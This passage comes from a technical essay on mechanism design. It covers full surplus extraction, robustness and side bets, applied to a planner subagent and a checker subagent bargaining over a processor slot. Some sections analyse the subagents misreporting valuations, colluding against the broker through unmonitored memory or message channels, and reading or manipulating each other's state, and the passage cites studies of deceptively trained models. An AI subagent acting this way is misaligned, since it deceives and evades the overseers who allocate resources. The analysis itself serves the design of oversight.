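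Their example has one bidder, whose value is 1 with probability 2/3 and 3 otherwise, and an outside signal that is high with probability 0.25 if the value is 1 and 0.75 if it is 3. A seller who knows these probabilities charges 4 if the signal is high and nothing if it is low. The bidder then expects to pay exactly its value, and revenue averages 1.67. If each signal probability could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the seller has to lower the expected payments by 0.4, and revenue falls to 1.27. Without the signal, the best fixed price earns 1.

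The number of samples needed depends on $d$, the distance in the Crémer–McLean construction from each belief row to the convex hull of the others. Albert and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of samples suffices to come within any chosen amount of full extraction. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest $d$. By that measure, the running example needs more than 600 times as many samples at $q = 0.51$ as at $q = 0.75$. They describe the bound as very loose, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute numbers.

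They also ran simulations with ten values, ten signals and a correlation of 0.5. A seller who treated the estimated distribution as exact lost money when samples were few, because the bets paid out more than they brought in. Even with 10,000 samples, this seller earned no more than one who avoided bets that a bidder could regret. The robust mechanism earned as much as the second seller when samples were few and clearly more from about 10,000 samples onwards. It needed fewer samples when the correlation was stronger. With few samples, it also helped to merge the ten signals into two, which loses some information but makes the rest easier to estimate.

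For trade, the designer can do better than these revenue results suggest, because the broker only has to break even. The following calculation is new. Suppose the designer knows only that $q$ is at least $q_L$, where $q_L > 1/2$. The broker uses the simple prices and requires both parties to take the bet designed for $q_L$. Neither party's report affects its own bet, so honesty is a dominant strategy at every $q$. The bets bring in an average of $(2q_L-1)S$ per meeting, whatever $q$ is, and the simple prices lose less as $q$ rises. The broker therefore breaks even with the same scale it would need if $q$ were exactly $q_L$.

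Suppose the designer has seen 2,500 past meetings and the levels matched in 55 percent of them. The standard error is 0.01, so a cautious lower bound is 0.53, which gives a scale of 2.9. A low-value buyer can then lose 1.55, compared with 0.69 if the designer knew that $q$ was 0.55. The scheme works for any $q$ from 0.53 to about 0.77. Above that, high-value buyers would expect to lose more on the bet than they gain from the trade. With only 400 past meetings, the lower bound would be 0.5, and no bet would be large enough.

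The last case is an example of a general limit. If payments are voluntary and incentive compatible for every $q$ above 0.5, they are also voluntary and incentive compatible at 0.5, because expected gains vary continuously with $q$. The broker loses at least 0.25 on average at 0.5, so it also loses money when $q$ is close enough to 0.5. Letting the payments depend on a fixed number of samples doesn't help, because the probabilities of the samples also vary continuously with $q$.

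*Mechanism Design with Unknown Correlated Distributions* (Albert, Conitzer and Stone, 2017) proves a similar result for revenue. It considers an infinite sequence of candidate distributions in which the correlation shrinks towards zero. The bidder knows which candidate is true, and the seller may ask the bidder to report it. Even so, no mechanism that uses a finite number of samples can guarantee noticeably more revenue than the seller could earn if the values were independent. The proof assumes that the beliefs in the limiting case lie strictly inside the hull of beliefs from other candidates. The paper also proves that if a distribution allows full extraction, one mechanism can extract nearly the full surplus under every distribution close enough to it.

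Other work also suggests that weak correlation is hard to exploit when someone has to learn it. *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Valuations from Samples* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for a nearly optimal auction, and concludes that such auctions are hard to learn unless the distribution is well behaved. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) studies a seller who doesn't know the correlation and wants the highest revenue it can guarantee. A second-price auction with a random reserve price achieves this, so side bets add nothing to the guarantee. However, the guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and a designer with good records of two subagents can rule out many bad cases.

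Most of these results are about revenue. Albert and colleagues suggest efficient mechanisms with balanced budgets as an area for future research. They note that Kosenok and Severinov's mechanism for three or more parties also requires knowing the distribution precisely, and they expect robust versions can approximate the mechanism.

### When beliefs are ambiguous

The subagents may be unsure of $q$ as well. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* covers this case by giving each type a set of possible beliefs instead of one. Lopomo and colleagues require each type to be willing to take part under every belief in its set, and not to prefer another type's fee schedule under any of them. For full extraction, each type must also expect to pay its whole rent under at least one of its beliefs.

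These sets may describe what the designer doesn't know about a party's beliefs. Alternatively, the party itself may have no single belief, and switch from one bet to another only if the second looks better under every probability it considers possible. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of such preferences in 1986.

Lopomo and colleagues show that full extraction is possible if no type's set of beliefs touches the convex hull of all the other types' sets. The construction is the same as before, except that the hyperplane separates sets instead of points. In their main example, each type's set consists of mixtures that put weight $1-\varepsilon$ on the type's original belief and weight $\varepsilon$ on an arbitrary belief. If the original beliefs satisfy the Crémer–McLean condition, full extraction remains possible when $\varepsilon$ is small enough and fails when it is large enough.

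In the running example, the two types' sets stay apart as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{2q-1}{2q}.$$

This threshold, which is a new calculation, is one third at $q = 0.75$ but only about 0.02 at $q = 0.51$. The designer can therefore tolerate quite vague beliefs if the subagents' information is strongly correlated.

When the sets overlap enough, the designer can't offer a menu. Suppose two types share a range of beliefs. Neither can be allowed to prefer the other's schedule under any of these beliefs, so the two schedules must have the same expected cost under each of them. If the shared range has full dimension, the schedules must be identical. Lopomo and colleagues show that the designer may then have to offer every type the same contract, and that under further conditions the best contract is a fixed fee with no bet. They see this as a possible explanation of why real contracts are simpler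 than Crémer and McLean's.

If $\varepsilon$ is small, full extraction therefore works in some whole regions of beliefs and fails in others, so it is neither typical nor exceptional in their model. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches one half, any two types' sets overlap and full extraction always fails. A designer has to compare the distance between the two types' forecasts with the uncertainty about those forecasts.

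### Reports that distort later estimates

If the designer estimates $q$ from the subagents' reports, their current reports affect later bets. A low estimate benefits the subagents because a low-value buyer then expects to win $(q-\hat q)S$ on its bet.

Suppose the designer always uses the last $n$ meetings, and consider a buyer with a value of 5 that claims a value of 1. (This calculation is new.) The lie turns a match into a mismatch with probability $q$ and a mismatch into a match with probability $1-q$, so it lowers the estimate by $(2q-1)/n$ on average. It affects the next $n$ meetings, and the buyer has a low value in half of them. Its total expected gain is

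$$n \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac{2q-1}{n}\cdot S = 2(1-q),$$

which is 0.98 at $q = 0.51$ and 0.5 at $q = 0.75$. Under exact full extraction, the lie costs the buyer nothing today. A larger $n$ doesn't help, since each lie then affects more meetings by a smaller amount.

Albert and colleagues also warn that a mechanism built on a wrong estimate may lead bidders to misreport, and that their reports then bias later estimates. The designer can avoid both problems by estimating $q$ from something the subagents' reports don't affect. For instance, the designer could measure how long each task took, or set a pair's bets using records from other copies of the same assistant.

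### Collusion against the broker

The broker takes the other side of both subagents' bets, so they can profit by coordinating their reports. Under full extraction at $q = 0.51$, for example, the broker loses about 47 whenever the reported levels match, so the subagents could agree to always report low levels. They can do this without revealing their types to each other, as long as the buyer passes part of its winnings to the seller, who would otherwise give up the slot for nothing.

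Stronger correlation reduces the damage. At $q = 0.75$, the broker collects at least 0.5 at every meeting, whatever the two report. If they have agreed to take part and know each other's types, lying helps them only when the cost is 0 and the value is 5. One of them then misreports so that their levels appear to match, which cuts their combined payment to the broker from 5 to 0.5. Trade stays efficient, but the broker's average income falls from 1.375 to about 0.81. These figures are new calculations.

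This second scheme requires the two parties to share what they know, and admitting to a high value or a low cost may weaken a party's position when they divide the savings. Their private information can therefore hinder collusion, just as it hinders trade. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modeled this obstacle in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000). Two agents with positively correlated private values decide on a public good, and a third party offers them a secret side contract that must itself be voluntary and incentive compatible. They found that the principal can no longer reach full efficiency. The result changes smoothly as correlation falls to zero, without the sudden jump between independent and slightly correlated types. When correlation is almost perfect, the principal comes close to full efficiency despite the collusion.

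Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim gave a more optimistic answer in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006). They showed that collusion costs the principal nothing in a large class of settings with risk-neutral agents, including some with correlated types. Their method in effect sells the project to the agents for a fixed price. The agents' joint profit then depends only on the decision that results, so they gain nothing by colluding to distort it.

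For the planner and the checker, this would mean the broker's balance is the same at every meeting. Once the broker returns that amount as a lump sum, the payments balance in every outcome, and the earlier result for two parties applies. Bets between two correlated parties cannot make lying costly, so this defence works in the running example only if $q$ is at least 0.6. With a suitable third subagent, Kosenok and Severinov's balanced fines also work when $q$ is lower. The three subagents then cannot gain from a joint lie, but two could still coordinate at the expense of the third.

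Two subagents might collude through a shared memory or a message channel that the designer doesn't monitor. If both run on the same trained model, they might arrive at the same reporting rule without exchanging messages. The designer can make collusion harder by blocking side payments, since the agreement to report low levels depends on them.

### Learning the other subagent's type

A side bet also gives a party a reason to find out what the other will report. Sushil Bikhchandani studied this incentive in *Information Acquisition and Full Surplus Extraction* (2010). Subagents may easily learn each other's reports in advance. For example, the planner might be able to read the checker's working notes.

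Suppose the planner can look at the checker's cost before deciding whether to take part and what to report. The figures here are new calculations. Under full extraction at $q = 0.75$, a planner with a value of 5 claims a value of 1 when the cost is 0, gaining 4.5 one time in four. A planner with a value of 1 takes part only when the cost is 0, gaining 0.5 three times in four. Looking is therefore worth 0.75 on average. At $q = 0.51$ it is worth about 25, more than fourteen times the gains from trade. Full extraction still works only if looking costs the planner more than it is worth.

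When each party has two types, the designer can remove the incentive by making both parties take the same bet whatever they report. The parties must commit to the bet when they know their own levels but not each other's. Under the simple prices, honest reporting is best whatever the other party reports, so the planner gains nothing by looking afterwards. With more types, this works if the belief rows are linearly independent. The designer must also be able to hold a subagent to its commitment, for example by taking a deposit.

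Recent work on predictions reaches a similar conclusion. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) studies auctions in which the seller has a machine-learning prediction of each buyer's value that may be wrong. In an example with one buyer, whose value is 1 or 2, the seller can extract the full surplus if the mechanism doesn't reveal the prediction to the buyer. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* reports that secrecy matters even when the mechanism must never make a buyer lose money. The ratio of what a seller can earn with a private signal to what it can earn with a public one has no upper limit.

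Full extraction also discourages a party from learning about itself. Suppose the planner must make an effort to learn whether its task is easy or hard. At $q = 0.75$, a planner that skips this and always claims a value of 1 expects to gain 0, the same as an informed planner. It therefore has no reason to make the effort, and the pair misses the trades in which both levels are high. The broker can correct this by raising the scale of the bet from 2 to 3 and returning part of the surplus as a lump sum. The uninformed planner then does 0.25 worse than the informed one, which is enough if making the effort reduces the planner's payoff by less than 0.25.

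*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) considers parties who don't yet know their own preferences. The planner, who designs the mechanism, pays them for predicting summary statistics of one another's reports, which gives them a reason to become informed. The planner doesn't need to know the distribution. But the method doesn't account for the cost of the payments, so two subagents without an outside source of money could not use it as it stands.

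### Hidden actions that change the distribution

*The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions* (Obara, 2003) covers both kinds of learning in a more general model. A principal first commits to a mechanism. The agents then choose actions that nobody else can observe, which may affect their payoffs, their own types and the other agents' types. After acting, each agent learns its type and reports it.

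The Crémer–McLean condition compares an agent's beliefs with those of its other types. Obara's condition also compares them with every belief the agent could have reached by choosing a different action. For each type $s_i$ and action profile $a$, it requires

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s_i, a) \notin \text{hull}\,\{\pi(\cdot \mid s_i', (a_i', a_{-i})) : (s_i', a_i') \neq (s_i, a_i)\},$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid s_i, a)$ is what an agent of type $s_i$ believes about the others' types, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. If the condition holds, the principal can extract the full surplus.

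The original condition holds for almost every distribution, but this one does not. For example, the planner's beliefs before it reads the checker's notes are always an average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards, weighted by the chance of each finding. Its honest beliefs therefore lie inside the hull, and changing the probabilities slightly doesn't move them out. The condition also fails whenever an action only gives an agent more information about the others.

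In Obara's example, each of two bidders can pay to learn about the object or pay the same amount to steal the other's information. As the stakes of the auction grow, the seller needs payments that depend more and more on the other bidder's report. Stealing then becomes more attractive than behaving as the seller wants, so full extraction fails.

A subagent may also be able to change the other's type. The planner writes the plans that the checker checks, so it can make the checker's task easier or harder. If the planner has taken a bet of scale $S$, it earns $S/100$ for each percentage point it adds to the chance that the checker's cost is 0. This is 0.98 at $q = 0.51$ and 0.02 at $q = 0.75$, the same amounts that an honest buyer loses from a designer's error of 0.01. Committing to the bet early doesn't help, because the planner can still change the checker's task afterwards. The designer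 has to keep the scale small or control what passes from one subagent to the other.

Obara found one more way to restore extraction. The principal has each agent choose its action at random, giving every action some chance, and then report both its type and the action it took. For almost all distributions, the principal can then design bets that extract the full surplus. The agents can still choose the efficient actions nearly all the time, so almost no surplus is lost. In the assistant, the planner would occasionally write an unusually hard or easy plan and report that it had done so. The checker's report would then be evidence about both the planner's type and its action. But if the unusual plans are very rare, or barely change what the planner expects the checker to report, the bets again have to be very large.

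## How much usable correlation shared inputs and shared training create

Whether side bets can work for a planner and a checker depends on the match probability $q$. Two parts of one system both already know much of what they have in common, and a bet on something both know can't separate one type from another. Correlation between two subagents can come from an input that both see, from separate noisy readings of a fact that neither sees, or from shared training, but only the noisy readings reliably give a designer something to base a bet on.

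### An input that both subagents see

The calculations here and in the next two subsections are new. In the running example at $q = 0.5$, the levels are independent and efficient trade falls short by 0.25. Suppose both subagents see the user's request, which is equally likely to be routine or urgent. An urgent request adds 10 to the planner's value and 10 to the checker's cost.

| Request | Checker's cost | Planner's value | Expected gains | Smallest total rents | Shortfall |
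|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Urgent | 10 or 14 | 11 or 15 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 |

Across all requests, value and cost now have a correlation of 25/29, or 0.86. The low and high levels give value and cost a variance of 4 each, and the request adds 25 to both variances and to the covariance. An analyst who fitted a normal distribution with this correlation would conclude from McAfee and Reny's formula that a broker can recover the planner's whole rent.

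The correlation doesn't reduce the rents. Planners with values of 11 and 15 both know that the request is urgent and think the checker's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 14, so no bet on the checker's report can separate them. The correlation is useful only to a designer who can't see the request. That designer can ask both subagents what the request was and fine them if their answers differ, and an honest pair never pays the fine. After that, the designer still has a shortfall of 0.25.

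Write $x$ for everything both subagents see, $v$ for the value and $c$ for the cost. The covariance between value and cost splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v,c) = E\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(v,c \mid x)\bigr] + \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(E[v \mid x],\,E[c \mid x]\bigr).$$

The second part comes from the shared input and is useless for side bets. In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 25.

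Testing the Crémer–McLean condition on past costs and values won't always reveal the problem. Suppose the shared input adds 0, 4 or 8 to both amounts, with equal probability. The value is then 1, 5, 9 or 13 and the cost is 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the records give this belief matrix for the planner:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

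The matrix passes because no row is a weighted average of the others, and the checker's matrix passes too. But the planner's matrix assumes that the planner knows only its own value. A planner with a value of 5 has also seen the shared input, so it knows whether the possible costs are 0 and 4 or 4 and 8. The shortfall is again 0.25 for every input, and if a designer relied on the matrix, some types would stay out or lie.

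A shared input can also create usable correlation. Suppose the planner's value and the checker's cost are independent, but a shared log records a warning whenever at least one of them is high. After a warning, a planner with a low value knows that the checker's cost is high, while a planner with a high value thinks the cost is equally likely to be low or high. The planner's forecast therefore depends on its value, so side bets can work. The designer has to measure the correlation given the shared input, which may be larger than the overall correlation.

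### Private readings of a hidden fact

Suppose neither subagent knows whether the shared problem is easy or hard, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each subagent works on its own part of the problem and gets a private impression of the difficulty, which is right with probability $a$. The errors are independent, and each subagent's value or cost is low or high according to its impression. The two levels then match with probability

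$$q = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

The side bets need this kind of correlation. If the impressions are right 90 percent of the time, the match probability $q$ is 0.82. If they are right about 72 percent of the time, $q$ reaches 0.6, where efficient trade needs neither bets nor a broker.

However, the shared input usually contains evidence about the hidden fact too. If both subagents read a request that looks difficult, each already expects the other to find its task hard. Here is how a subagent's forecast depends on its own level when impressions are 90 percent accurate:

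| Probability of a hard problem, given the shared input | Forecast that the other's level is high, if own level is high | Same forecast, if own level is low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

Lying reduces a subagent's average payoff by the spread between the bet's payoffs multiplied by the difference in the last column. When the shared input makes a hard problem 99 percent likely, the spread has to be about ten times as large to produce the same reduction as when the input is uninformative. The match probability is 0.82 in every row, so on its own it is a poor guide to the required spread when one level is much more common than the other.

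A shared input counts as seen only if the subagents have worked out what it implies. Two subagents may have the same thousand pages of source code without knowing how hard it is to find a bug in it. The difficulty is then still hidden from both, and each subagent's partial search gives it a private signal about that difficulty.

### What common training contributes

If one trained model runs both subagents, the planner may understand the checker very well. It may know that the checker loses 0 by giving up the slot during an easy task and 4 during a hard one. But it can't infer from this whether the checker's current task is easy or hard. Shared training does make it more plausible that the two subagents agree on how probable each possible situation is, as the theorems require.

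Training can also give two subagents similar tastes. Suppose some training runs produce assistants in which both subagents care a lot about processor time, which adds 10 to both amounts, while other runs add nothing. A researcher comparing many assistants would again find a correlation of 0.86. But if both subagents within an assistant know what their training did, their shared taste is another input that both have seen.

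The correlation becomes usable if the subagents don't already know what taste they share. A planner that discovers it has a strong taste for processor time can infer that the checker, trained on the same data, probably has one too. A planner without that taste would make a different forecast, so the designer could use bets on the checker's report. The correlation is unlikely to last, because both subagents would learn their common taste after a few meetings. A private interest that arose in only one of them would remain hidden, like the planner's bias in the earlier example.

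### Arguments for and against usable correlation

The best argument for usable correlation is that subagents in working systems often see different things. The planner may have read the project's documentation while the checker has run its tests. An ambiguous request or a badly designed library makes both jobs harder, and each subagent notices this through its own work. There are many such hidden facts, and no short shared summary covers them all. If they affect the two jobs in many different ways, exact failures of the Crémer–McLean condition should be rare. Efficient trade may also need little correlation, since impressions that are right 73 percent of the time are enough in the running example.

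However, whoever builds the system wants the subagents to coordinate, and so puts the most relevant information where both can see it. The information that stays private is then mostly what nobody thought worth sharing, such as what one subagent happened to find in its search or an unusual preference, and this is the information least likely to be correlated. If two language-model subagents receive exactly the same text and draw their random numbers separately, their outputs are statistically independent given the text and the models' weights, however similar they look. More capable subagents also learn more from the shared text, so private readings add less.

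The argument against seems stronger when subagents share a full context, and the argument for seems stronger when they use different tools and exchange only short messages. A designer would have to measure how much correlation remains in the second case.

### How to measure it

A designer could measure usable correlation as follows:

1. **Fix the shared context.** Choose one set of instructions, shared memory and earlier messages, and keep the models' weights the same throughout.
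2. **Vary the private situations together.** Draw the hidden facts afresh each time from the process that produces them in practice, then let each subagent receive its own documents, test results or partial work. Drawing the two private situations separately would destroy the correlation the experiment is meant to find.
3. **Elicit each valuation through choices.** Offer the planner the slot at a randomly drawn price and carry out its decision, then do the same for the checker at a price for giving the slot up. Neither choice affects the price, so misrepresenting its value doesn't help the subagent. Each subagent should decide without seeing the other's choice.
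4. **Predict one from the other.** Estimate the checker's cost from the shared context alone, then add everything the planner privately knows, and compare the two predictions on new draws.
5. **Test the belief matrix.** Build each subagent's matrix for this context, compute the distance from each row to the hull of the others, and compare the rents if a row fails.
6. **Repeat for other contexts.** Average the results according to how often each context occurs.

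If the planner's private information is just its value, the average improvement in the logarithm of the predicted probability in step 4 estimates the conditional mutual information,

$$I(v;c \mid x) = E\left[\log\frac{p(c \mid v,x)}{p(c \mid x)}\right].$$

In the running example this is 0.13 at $q = 0.75$ and 0.005 at $q = 0.55$, using natural logarithms. Even the smaller value could be enough for efficient trade if the subagents can cover the bets.

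Step 5 needs a baseline because estimated rows differ by chance. To get one, the designer can randomly re-pair planners and checkers from different draws of the same context and recompute the distances. The remaining distance is sampling error. Grouping types that make the same forecasts also reduces the data required. d'Aspremont and Crémer show that the joint distribution is the product of the distribution over these independence classes and each agent's distribution within its class. The same factorization holds for two agents. In the earlier example of the planner's bias, where each subagent has four types in two classes, the designer would have to estimate 7 probabilities instead of 15.

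Real contexts rarely repeat exactly, so the designer will probably have to use a simulated environment, or group similar contexts and accept that some of the measured correlation comes from differences between the contexts in a group.

### Correlated errors and similar outputs

Several recent studies measure how alike language models are, although they don't study bargaining. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard this happened 42 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On the second the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often,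 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These figures measure how models' answers correlate conditional on the correct answer. Side bets require correlation conditional on the question, which both models see. If most models wrongly choose option B on a particular question, their errors agree, but a model that has read the question can already predict this. Its own choice of B may give it no further information about the other model's choice. The models also have no stake in the answer, so they have no valuations to hide.

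Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, which is closer to measuring valuations. For the 450 pairs they labelled by hand, they subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the residuals. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their regression gives a correlation of about 0.65. But both models' residuals contain the same human rating, so if all three ratings were independent and equally variable, the residuals would still have a correlation of 0.5. The models also read the same résumé, so even a large correlation wouldn't show that either had private information about the other's rating.

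Research on the similarity of models' writing has a related problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then compared the responses using vectors that represent their meaning. In the 25 models the paper describes in detail, the average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The paper's revised version describes this lower range as only a reference for the scale, because such pairs usually answer different requests.

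*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8, the original paper's main threshold. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same request. A smaller effect remains, since the original paper's same-request pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often.

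The comparison holds the shared input fixed, as step 1 of the measurement requires, but similar responses can still be uncorrelated. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses compared it to a river. Two responses drawn independently from that pool would both mention a river about 65 percent of the time, but knowing one would not help predict the other. If two subagents' valuations were similar for this reason, the subagents would have little private information and no usable correlation.

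### How well models predict themselves and each other

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's description of its own behaviour is really about that model. They studied six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, running the frontier models both with and without extra reasoning. In nine evaluations they measured how often a model did something, such as abandoning a correct answer when challenged, under different conditions. They then correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction:

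| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models therefore had in common most of what made their behaviour predictable. The fraction of reliable variation that other models' behaviour didn't explain ranged from about 0.04 for general capability to about 0.97 for following policies during long tasks. This fraction is only an upper limit on what a model could know privately about its own behaviour.

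These results measure knowledge of general tendencies. The conditions are public, and averaging over many responses removes anything specific to one occasion. The evidence suggests that a planner and a checker could each have a reasonable model of the other's dispositions without any information about the other's current state.

Other studies disagree about whether a model has special access to itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models trained on the same task. Song and colleagues argue that models predict similar models better, and found no further advantage when a model predicts itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help an observer predict its behaviour more than explanations from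 other model families do, even when the other models are stronger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall results mixed. If Song and colleagues are right, two subagents running on the same model have few trained dispositions that are private from each other.

An experiment in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) could be adapted to test whether a subagent's current valuation is private from its copy. In the experiment, a model writes a sentence and then estimates its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. The same model, used only as a reader, and a different model also estimate the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. If the writer's estimate were more accurate than that of a reader with the same weights, the writer would have information that its copy lacks. The adapted test would replace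 the temperature with the value of a processor slot.

This research also affects how a designer should elicit valuations. Blandfort and Pawar found that models report less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a study in which models reported how much weight they gave to different considerations in a choice. After the models were trained on accurate self-reports, the correlation between reported and actual weights reached about 0.75 in new domains. For weights the models had before the study, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in another. But those weights are stable, while a subagent's need for a slot changes with each task, so observing its actual choices at random prices is a safer way to measure its valuation than asking.

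### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a participant according to how well its report predicts someone else's, so nobody has to know the true answer. It relies on correlation in much the same way as side bets. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. A separate expert model then estimates the probability of another participant's answer, with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

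$$\log \Pr(\text{other's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{other's answer}).$$

If the participants and the expert share a prior, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. If their priors differ, answering honestly is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it on 37,079 questions to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scores relied on an expert with only 135 million parameters. The scores also separated honest from deceptive participants better when the expert was much smaller than the participants.

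The scoring formula has the same form as the mutual information in the proposed measurement, but its result depends on what the expert knows. A weak expert may find one answer very informative about another because it can't solve the problem, while a participant that has already solved it may learn nothing from its own answer about what others will say. Designing a side bet therefore requires comparing the subagents' own forecasts. The private information here is also an answer to a factual question, not the value of something a participant wants. The participants have no good to trade and can't decline to take part, and the theorems don't cover collusion.

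*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that the models' signals are correlated but independent once the true answer is known, like noisy readings of a hidden fact. It justifies this by noting that the models run separately. Separate runs make answers independent given the question and the weights, but the answers can still be correlated given the true answer, as Kim and colleagues found. When two subagents make the same mistake about the same input, their agreement looks like independent evidence but isn't.

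*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI agents on research in economic theory, includes an example of a scheme that failed for lack of statistical dependence. One method's peer-prediction scheme was meant to reward honest grading, but it scored each grader with a statistic that was, by construction, independent of the grader's own information. A grader could then do at least as well by always giving the same grade, and the method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme. Removing the shared input from two subagents' valuations may likewise leave no usable correlation.

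### Bargaining between language models

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, each played both buyer and seller against every model, including copies of themselves, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum, and both saw the product's description and historical prices.

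The researchers assigned the private prices at random. If a product's lowest historical price is $L$ and its highest is $H$, the seller's minimum is uniform between $0.6L$ and $0.9L$, and the buyer's maximum is uniform between $0.4L$ and $H + 0.1(H-L)$. Both tend to be higher for expensive products, but they are drawn separately, so they are independent for a given product.

This closely resembles the running example with routine and urgent requests. Suppose each product's highest price is twice its lowest, and the standard deviation of the lowest price across products equals the mean lowest price. A new calculation then gives a correlation of 0.86 between the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum price. This correlation falls to zero once both parties have seen the product.

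The models usually respected their limits. They accepted a losing price in fewer than 1 percent of the negotiations where a good deal was possible. When no good deal existed, sellers accepted a losing price in at most 2.3 percent of cases. The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling and conceded gradually, which gave it the largest share of the gains and the most agreements. The instructions recommended ambitious opening offers, so the results don't show that models would misrepresent their values without prompting.

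Bergemann and colleagues therefore measure how models bargain when someone else assigns their values, and their design leaves no usable correlation. A small change would test side bets. For each product, the researchers could draw the two limits from a correlated distribution, tell both models the distribution, and let a broker offer each model bets on the other's report. This would show whether language models accept and respond to such bets, but not how correlated the valuations of real subagents are.

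### Whether the parts have separate interests

Most of this evidence concerns whole models, and if the planner and checker are parts of a single trained network, it isn't obvious that they have separate interests. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that systems in which one language model delegates to others have both private information and conflicting goals. Information is private because each agent has its own limited context, parameters that are hard to interpret, and reasoning that the supervising model may not see. As evidence of conflicting goals, the paper cites experiments in which models deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had assigned. But those experiments involve complete models, so they are weak evidence that the parts of one network compete.

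Standard training gives some reason to doubt that subagents have separate interests. When training adjusts every part of a network to improve a single measure of success, it tends to remove any exaggeration of a part's needs that hurts overall performance. Separate interests seem more likely if the designer trains the parts with different rewards, or if one part mainly serves a task that the other doesn't. They could also survive where they rarely affect the overall result.

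Parts can have different functions without being in conflict. A designer could test for conflict by holding a part's information fixed and changing what it gains from each report. If the part changes its report to benefit itself at the expense of the whole, there is a bargaining problem. If it never does, the designer can ask each part for its value and give the slot to whichever needs it more. The correlation then doesn't matter, because there are no information rents to remove.

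### When one subagent can read the other's state

Subagents may have separate interests but no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can prove their private information, or type, to each other and can commit to disclosing it only under certain conditions. After learning its type, each agent submits a device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other agents' devices. If every device is the expected one, the agents reveal their types and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits a different device, the others withhold their information from it and punish it.

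DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such agents can reach any feasible outcome that gives each type at least what it could expect under the worst punishment available. The outcome doesn't have to be incentive compatible, because an agent can't prove a false type. This removes the obstacle in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem without requiring correlated private information.

In the running example, the planner and checker could agree to reveal their amounts and, whenever the value exceeds the cost, trade at the price halfway between them, which would be 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5. If either refused to reveal, there would be no trade. Under this agreement, no type would lose, every payment would go from buyer to seller, and trade would be efficient at any $q$. A planner with a value of 5 would have an incentive to claim a value of 1, but it couldn't prove that claim.

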